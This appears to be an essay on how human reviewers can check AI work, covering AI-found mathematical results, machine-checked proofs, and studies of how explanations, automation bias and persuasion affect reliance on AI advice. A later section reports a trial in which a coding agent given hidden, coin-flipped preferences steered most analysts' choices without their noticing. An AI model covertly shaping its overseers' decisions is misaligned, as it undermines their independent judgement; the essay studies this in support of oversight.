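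In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three variables that breaks the rule. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out. With u standing for 1 + xy, the three outputs are:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra. For the second input, for example, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. Checking the determinant takes some calculus, but *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short computer code that verifies the example. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently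 confirms the result in Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs.

If the conjecture were true, no map could pass this test. A false claim could get through only if the checking went wrong, which is very unlikely once several people and programs have checked it separately. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous and does not depend on the AI's record or on how well anybody argued. Alpöge did not try to persuade anyone in the social media announcement, which Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its title.

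The evidence also outweighs any contrary verdict. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the conjecture was still open, presumably because its training data was older than the news. Someone relying on Claude's general record in mathematics would have had a reason to believe this, but someone who had worked through the three inputs would have had no reason to.

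Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree as high as 18, with 1,329 non-constant terms that all have to cancel. Tao points out that this is far more than the 120 coefficients of a general degree-seven polynomial in three variables, and he thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found such a map. Such an asymmetry helps an overseer a great deal, because she can confirm work that she could not have done herself.

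The map came with no account of why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which terms appear in it but leave their coefficients as an open problem. Tao gives a more geometric explanation, which other mathematicians worked out after the discovery. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Small changes to the inputs don't mix the factors up, which is why the map is reversible close to each point. This explanation adds almost nothing to confidence that the counterexample is correct, but it may well help with related problems, such as the two-variable version of the conjecture, which is still open.

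### A proof with a certificate

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that in a certain kind of polynomial, some single variable must always have a noticeable effect on the result. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had a complete proof on the third day of running an unreleased Anthropic model. Most proofs are too long to check by hand in an afternoon. This one passed the checks of Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument.

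Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he does not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. He believes it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts have gone over the proof and understood it. Four of them, at MIT and Stanford, have already written an exposition.

The two reasons guard against different mistakes. Human readers can miss a bad step. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture, but they withdrew it after another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, found an apparently fatal flaw in a single lemma, according to an update to Aaronson's blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Lean would have rejected an invalid step. But it can't check whether the theorem is the one that mathematicians care about, and experts who understand the argument would be likely to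 notice if it wasn't. Since the two checks are unlikely to fail together, passing both is much stronger evidence than passing either alone.

A certificate is weaker evidence when one has only heard about it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof of a result he left open in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is "supposedly" a Lean formalisation. He was then relying on testimony, as most people do with most mathematics. But anyone who doubts a published certificate can download it and rerun the check, which nobody can do with an expert's assurance.

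### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a formal statement follows from certain assumptions, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Ramos and colleagues included a proof that the entries of their formal Jacobian correspond to the intended ones in the Jacobian counterexample. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean formalisation of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof.

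In software, a formal statement can differ widely from the intended one. Suppose the coding agent adds a machine-checked proof that no two payment requests share an identifier, when the reviewer wants a proof that every retry of one order carries the *same* identifier. If the shop creates a new identifier each time it retries a payment, the agent's theorem is true, but the customer pays twice. The reviewer might notice the problem by reading the one-line theorem slowly, but not by rechecking the steps of the proof.

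Overseers also need to read a proof's assumptions. A proof about the shop's code may assume that the provider rejects duplicate identifiers, which only the provider can confirm.

Even a perfect proof of the right statement establishes only that statement. Suppose that of every 100 changes that reach this stage, 82 are safe, 12 could charge someone twice, and 6 have some other fault. If the AI can prove that a change won't charge anyone twice whenever that is true, the proof rules out the 12 and leaves 88 changes, 82 of them safe. The reviewer's confidence that the change is safe should then rise from 82% to about 93%, and to raise it further she has to look for the other faults.

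People also draw conclusions that a theorem does not support. Aaronson recounts that after the Aaronson-Ambainis proof came out, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum speedup, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It does not apply to the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, because that algorithm exploits a repeating pattern and the theorem is about random data.

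### Which explanations can justify the largest revisions

The table ranks kinds of explanation by how much each can raise a reviewer's confidence in the claim. The order is a judgement based on how hard it would be to produce each kind for a false claim.

| Explanation | What the reviewer has to do | How far it can raise her credence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof, or a counterexample she can work through | Run the check, and read the statement and its assumptions | Almost to certainty, for that exact statement |
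| Test she can rerun | Run it, and confirm that it would fail on faulty code | A long way, for the situations it covers |
| Specific claim about the material, such as the identifier on a retry | Look it up | Moderately, from 82% to 90% in the example |
| Citation | Open the source and see whether it supports the claim | As far as the source deserves, and hardly at all if she leaves it unopened |
| Stated probability | Compare earlier figures with outcomes | To about that figure if the record is good, otherwise very little |
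| Reasoning trace or summary | Look for errors, doubts and skipped checks | Slightly |
| Heatmap | See whether it highlights relevant parts | Slightly, and only if it is faithful |
| Post-hoc rationale with nothing to look up | Judge whether it sounds right | Hardly at all |

The explanations in the lower rows are more useful for lowering a credence than for raising it. A trace in which the model stops trying to fix a failing test, or a heatmap that highlights a comment but not the payment code, is a good reason to stop, because few systems would produce either after examining a change properly.

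An explanation's place in the table also depends on the reader. The remark about identifiers belongs in the third row for someone who can follow the retry code, but for anyone else it belongs in the bottom row, with explanations that merely sound right.

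## Whether reviewers can tell sound explanations from unsound ones

The payments reviewer's confidence rose from 82% to 90% only because the example assumed how often explanations of safe and unsafe changes pass her check. A real reviewer rarely knows these rates. Researchers can estimate them for groups of people by showing participants AI answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many they accept with and without an explanation.

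Reviewers' average accuracy is a poor measure of whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones, because when the AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often also raises their accuracy. Measuring this ability requires comparing how often they accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Their 27 participants, all master's students in science and technology subjects, each attempted up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the panel that completes a grid of shapes. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was a short text for some puzzles and a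 heatmap for others. Students earned money for every right answer, and the researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. Reading the explanation then raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after reading its explanation. With only 27 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

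In a larger puzzle study, 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles. Twenty worked without AI. The rest were split into four groups of 20, which saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a text explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the AI groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

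Error recovery seemed to differ more. Students with text explanations reached the right answer on 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. But the differences across the four groups were not statistically significant, since chance would produce gaps this large about 5.5% of the time if the format had no effect. The texts and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so even a real gap might have come more from the systems than from the format.

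Explanations did much better in the third study. Eighty students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which asks people to analyse short arguments. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and was again right on six of the ten. One group saw explanations by ChatGPT-5, and another saw explanations by human experts.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
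|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, and they did significantly better than each of the other groups. So people who aren't experts can sometimes use an AI's explanations to tell its good answers from its bad ones, though these students still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

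The recovery figures come from just four questions. Each group of 20 students faced 80 wrong answers. Students who saw the AI's explanations recovered from 38, and those who saw only its answers recovered from 22. An obvious slip in ChatGPT-5's reasoning on one question could account for most of that gap. Showing probabilities may have worked badly because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

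### Readers who cannot solve the problem

The LSAT students could reread the question and test the argument against it, but the high-school graduates in the study by Palod and colleagues mostly could not, because their problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

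Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided argument that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. In the table, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right.

| Explanation | All answers accepted | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
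|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 60.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| One-sided | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58.0% | 56.2% |
| Two-sided | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. With the two-sided explanation, they accepted the same share of answers as people who saw no explanation, but more of those answers were right. So the arguments against the answer did not just make people more suspicious of every answer.

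The evidence for two-sided explanations is weak. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share accepted, from 54% to 47%, amounts to about seven answers and could easily be chance. People who read full traces made just as many correct judgements overall (60.4%), because they accepted more of the right answers. The two formats differ more when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does nine times as much harm, as in the payments example, errors in judging 100 right and 100 wrong answers would do about 510 units of harm with traces and about 454 with two-sided explanations.

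A reviewer who told right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided group did would still learn little. She would accept right answers about 1.4 times as often as wrong ones. At that rate, accepting an answer would raise the payments reviewer's confidence in it from 82% to about 87%, short of the 90% she needs.

Participants' sense that a reasoning trace had helped them was a poor guide to whether it had. They found traces helpful 56.5% of the time, and in those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so finding a trace unhelpful was a useful warning. The pattern was reversed for two-sided explanations, where participants judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't.

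The benefit also depended on how much people already knew. Among those who thought they might solve a problem given more time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with a two-sided explanation and 47.4% with only an answer. People who said they knew the answer immediately did better with no explanation (80.0%) than with a two-sided one (61.5%). These last two figures come from few judgements, but a two-sided explanation can only confuse someone who already knows the right answer, because it includes an argument against that answer.

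### More persuasive explanations

If explanations work mainly by persuading, more persuasive ones should do more harm when the AI is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 lay people recruited online. Each participant read short tables of facts about 20 people. Half the participants predicted whether each person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether each student had passed a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The AI's predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right, which most overseers do not.

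Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often when they had explanations, most clearly when the style was neutral. Reliance declined with extreme persuasion, perhaps because people found it overdone.

People relied more on the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and in some cases the increase was larger for the wrong ones. If people had followed every prediction 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy should have risen by about 4 points, because an AI that is right 70% of the time would gain them 7 right answers per 100 and lose them 3. Accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that they had become slightly worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues found this pattern in an analysis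 they had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The researchers started timing only once the full text had appeared, so the extra time did not include waiting for it. A reviewer with forty changes to check would spend that extra time without becoming more accurate.

### Lay people and doctors

Professional overseers know more about their subject than most participants in these experiments. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with doctors, though on different tasks. The 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its diagnosis and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a text explanation from a language model. The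 table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| Shown with the diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations produced the largest gains when the AI was right and the largest losses when it was wrong. Because the AI was mostly right, they produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for confidence alone. If the effects stayed the same size, text would beat confidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. If following the AI into an error did nine times as much harm as missing a right answer, that threshold would rise to about 92%.

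Lay people could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people benefited more from poorly rated texts than from poorly rated heatmaps or sets of similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The texts rarely contained invented details. In one case where the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the text noted that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which can also be true of harmless moles.

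The 153 doctors were primary care physicians, who see skin problems but are not dermatologists. They named the condition in a photograph without a list to choose from, helped by an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis was 11.5% without the AI and 21.5 percentage points higher with it. Text explanations helped least, adding 17.7 points compared with about 25.8 for the AI's diagnosis alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

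Wrong diagnoses from the AI barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much, and a doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another would not change it. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence. A larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right, which suggests that training offers some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the persuasive effect as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

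That protection may depend on when doctors see the explanation. The share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw a text explanation before making their own diagnosis than among those who diagnosed first. This is another reason for the payments reviewer to write down her 60% before opening anything.

Text explanations did help the doctors judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. But lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when a text explanation accompanied a wrong diagnosis. An explanation that leaves a doctor's diagnosis unchanged can therefore be useful if it helps the doctor decide which cases to send to a specialist.

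Specialists seem to gain a little accuracy from explanations as well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### A trial of explanation formats with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 cases with scans, taken from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or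 step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more than those with a bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points more than those with a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their breakdown only partly supports this. The table gives ranges where the rates differed between sound and flawed explanations, and for the list it counts only the first item.

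| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists shown an AI's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those shown a list, but no more often than those shown only a diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). Perhaps they recognised those diagnoses as correct on their own, in which case their decisions didn't depend on the reasoning.

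Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of that format remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant among the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this last comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

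The result for lists is more striking, because doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop considering a sixth option because a list of five looks complete. A list of five risks that the AI has ruled out might mislead a code reviewer in the same way.

### The cost of checking

One proposed reason for these mixed results is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose, often without noticing, between engaging with a task and accepting the AI's answer, by weighing the effort of engaging against what they would gain by being right. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without doing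 either.

Suppose the payments reviewer is 82% confident that the change is safe, which leaves an 18% chance that it is unsafe, and that catching an unsafe change is worth 200 minutes of her time. Tracing all the retry code would take her an hour and catch 90% of faults. That is worth 0.18 × 0.9 × 200, or about 32 minutes on average, so she would do better to skip it. But if the AI's explanation includes the location where the identifier is set, she can check it in 5 minutes. If this check catches 60% of faults, it is worth about 22 minutes. If a fault did ten times as much damage, tracing all the code would also be worth the hour.

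Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online workers. The participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, a task that needed no expertise. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people followed wrong suggestions. In hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve unaided, it reduced these mistakes. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too. When the same path was given in words, such as "left, up, right", people did no better than with the suggestion alone. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

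In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Together they faced 45 wrong suggestions, so the true rate of following them could be as high as about 7%, even if those decisions were independent. The blue path also did more than explain the answer, because a program that can detect a crossed wall could reject the answer by itself. The equivalent for a code change is a failing automated test.

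In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They liken a maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They think an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for judging a single answer, though it may matter for debugging the AI.

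Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, and look for cases where a person with an AI did better than either alone. This happened in all five experiments whose explanations they classify as allowing verification. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well without the explanation. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already public, so knowing the results may have influenced what they counted as verification.

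### Where the account fits, and what to request

The puzzle studies by Cohen and colleagues fit the account well. Readers have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into the picture before checking it, just as they would with a maze path written out in words. When the evidence is in an image, a diagram or a long file, the reviewer should ask the AI to mark it there. For the payments change, she should ask for the line that sets the identifier and a test she can run, instead of a description of how retries work.

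The account also explains why accuracy did not change in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Participants could already see every fact that the explanations discussed, and no discussion of those facts would have shown whether a particular student had passed. For a forecast like this, a reviewer should ask for the AI's record on similar cases.

The LSAT result is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. They put written reasons for logic questions among the explanations that do not allow verification, yet ChatGPT-5's reasons improved both acceptance of right answers and recovery from wrong ones. The account could still hold if testing an argument step by step takes less effort than constructing one, but then the experts' explanations should have worked about as well, and they didn't. Students rated the AI's explanations clearer, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for the experts',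 which may have made them easier to check. But nobody measured the effort of checking separately, and without that measurement the account can be adjusted afterwards to fit almost any result. A reviewer facing an argument of this kind should still ask for every step, with each one tied to a particular sentence of the specification or contract, so that she can check the step against that sentence.

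The account doesn't explain why explanations sometimes do harm. It implies that an explanation that doesn't make checking easier should neither help nor harm, as with the written maze directions. But Xu and colleagues' lay participants followed wrong diagnoses more often when they had a text explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation gives people a feeling of understanding and changes what they see, so that after reading about an irregular border, they find one in the photograph. The harm is likely to be greatest when wrong answers come with plausible reasons. An AI's mistakes are seldom as visible as those in the mazes, where every wrong answer came with a path through a wall.

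For lay users, Xu and colleagues suggest similar images as a safer alternative to text, because they encourage comparison. Their results only weakly support this, since similar images did less harm than text when the AI was wrong, but slightly more than showing confidence alone. Someone who lacks the knowledge to test an explanation is probably safest with the AI's answer without an explanation, its track record, and a person to refer doubtful cases to.

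Doctors fit the account in one respect. According to Xu, quoted by Zewe, a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's against it, so an explanation saves less work. An expert reviewer can therefore start with the bare answer and request reasons where it conflicts with her own view. The radiology trial suggests asking for the reasoning behind one answer rather than for a ranked list. But under the account, step-by-step reasoning should also have exposed more wrong diagnoses than a bare answer did, and it did not.

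Two-sided explanations seem to help most when a reader can act on them. In the study by Palod and colleagues, they improved on a bare answer by 17 points among people who thought they could solve the problem with more time, and by 10 points among those who did not know how to solve it. An argument against the answer may have shown the first group which step to test. The payments reviewer could ask the AI for the strongest case that the change is unsafe, and it might reply that a new identifier could appear after a time-out. She could then test that or ask a payments specialist to.

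## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The payments reviewer can follow a wrong verdict from the AI or reject a right one. A faulty change reaches customers if she believes a wrong "safe" label, or if the AI correctly labels the change "unsafe" and she merges it anyway because she liked the code. In the earlier count of 1,000 changes, most of those that looked good to her but that the AI labeled "unsafe" were faulty.

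Which error does more harm depends partly on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A reviewer who always follows it makes 10 mistakes. A sceptical colleague who catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones makes 10 mistakes too. If the AI got 99 right, rejecting a single right answer would cancel the benefit of catching the wrong one.

### From aviation to medicine

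Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the plane's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it monitored the systems better.

People who had the computer missed problems it didn't point out (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission). The payments reviewer would make an error of omission if she never thought about dropped connections because the AI's description didn't mention them. She would make an error of commission if her own test charged a card twice and she still merged the change because the AI had called it safe.

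An overseer's own omissions are probably harder for her to catch, because there is no claim to disagree with. She could check every statement in the AI's explanation and still miss a fault that the explanation leaves out.

Doctors make similar errors with computer advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical decision support systems made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger difference among radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Because this compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, part of the 37-point gap may be help from the right suggestions.

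The 7% of overturned judgements in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues understates how readily experts give way when the AI is wrong. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all 560 assisted assessments, or about 39 of them, but advice can mislead an expert into dropping a correct judgement only where the expert was right and the AI wrong. If there were 120 such cases (an invented figure), the experts gave way in about a third of them.

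Some counts instead overstate over-reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. The AI also ran in the background of consultations where doctors couldn't see its suggestions, and there they matched its wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. Only the 17-point difference can be attributed to seeing the suggestion, and even that could be due to chance.

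Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute tested whether doctors stop following a bad AI system once they see what happens to their patients. In two online experiments, published in *PLOS Digital Health* and described by the Russian medical news site Medical Insider, they asked 223 doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven value. An AI labelled each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond to the drug. After deciding whether to give a patient the drug, the doctor learned whether that patient had recovered.

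The doctors often kept following wrong labels although the outcomes contradicted them. In one experiment, they failed to recognise that the drug had no effect.

A possible reason is that following the labels produces misleading experience. Suppose 70% of patients recover with or without the drug, and the AI labels 100 of them as likely to respond. A doctor who treats 80 of the 100 will see 56 recoveries after treatment and only 14 without it. The 56 are easy to remember as successes, but the recovery rate is 70% in both groups. A code reviewer could make the same mistake by counting the AI-approved changes that caused no trouble without checking how many changes cause no trouble anyway.

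### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

The questions in these experiments had known right answers, but overseers also approve choices that have more than one reasonable answer, such as how to measure whether a programme worked. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, studied such choices. The researchers asked 50 professionals trained in causal inference (using data to work out what caused what) to analyse a farm advisory service with the coding agent Claude Code.

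The farms belonged to a fictional cooperative. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to drop it. On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices:

- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time or compare their levels with statistical adjustments
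- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms only or for all members
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent made an honest case for its side. It had instructions not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

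| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Analytical choices that matched the agent's preference | 86% (50% by chance) |
| Switched sides when the agent opposed a view they had already taken | 60% |
| Repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
| Mentioned the agent in any of their answers | 15% |
| Rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's | 52% |

The 60% switching rate covers only analysts who had taken a side before the agent opposed it. Changing one's mind during an analysis is normal, so the useful comparison is with analysts whose view the agent supported. Their rate was 53 points lower, or about 7%.

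The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, shifting recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points (not statistically significant, p = 0.069). But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

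An analyst could reject the agent's advice about the recommendation and still reach the conclusion that the agent's earlier advice had made likely. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial, explains that each choice in the task could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. The threshold was 3% to 4%, so the choice of measure could make a programme that seemed to fail seem to succeed.

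Few of the analysts seem to have felt pressure. According to Cornelißen, none of them suspected that somebody had set the agent's preferences, and those who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change, which is a further reason for overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's.

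These analysts did not follow wrong advice in the usual sense, because both options were defensible each time. Following the agent may even have been sensible. The other 11 of the 61 recruited analysts worked without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The groups may have differed in other ways, since the 11 had chosen to work without AI, according to 新智元. But an analyst who saw the agent write good code had some reason to listen to its advice on methods too.

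A problem arises when someone else treats the analyst's signature as a separate expert judgement. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. A colleague who checks the work only for mistakes will find nothing, because neither option was a mistake. In the payments example, the agent might suggest judging the new retry code by how many payments eventually succeed. That measure is reasonable, but it counts a payment that went through twice as a full success.

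The trial had only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the farming. Cornelißen notes that nearly a third of them had at most two years of experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent. Still, an agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents therefore also favour particular options, though they may argue for them less persistently.

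### When experts give good advice too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions and compared their revised estimates with what Bayes' rule would recommend. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's errors as independent of their own, although both were judging the same images.

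These two mistakes can partly cancel out. Suppose the payments reviewer starts at 60% and treats the AI's verdict as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Because she distrusts AI, she counts the verdict at half strength, which multiplies her odds by the square root of 3, or about 1.7, and brings her to 72%. If the true ratio is only 1.5 because she and the AI tend to miss the same faults, the correct answer is 69%, so she is nearly right by luck. Correcting her distrust without teaching her about the overlap would take her to 82% and make her less accurate.

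For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the ideal weight. It assumes that the errors of the person and the AI are independent and average out to zero:

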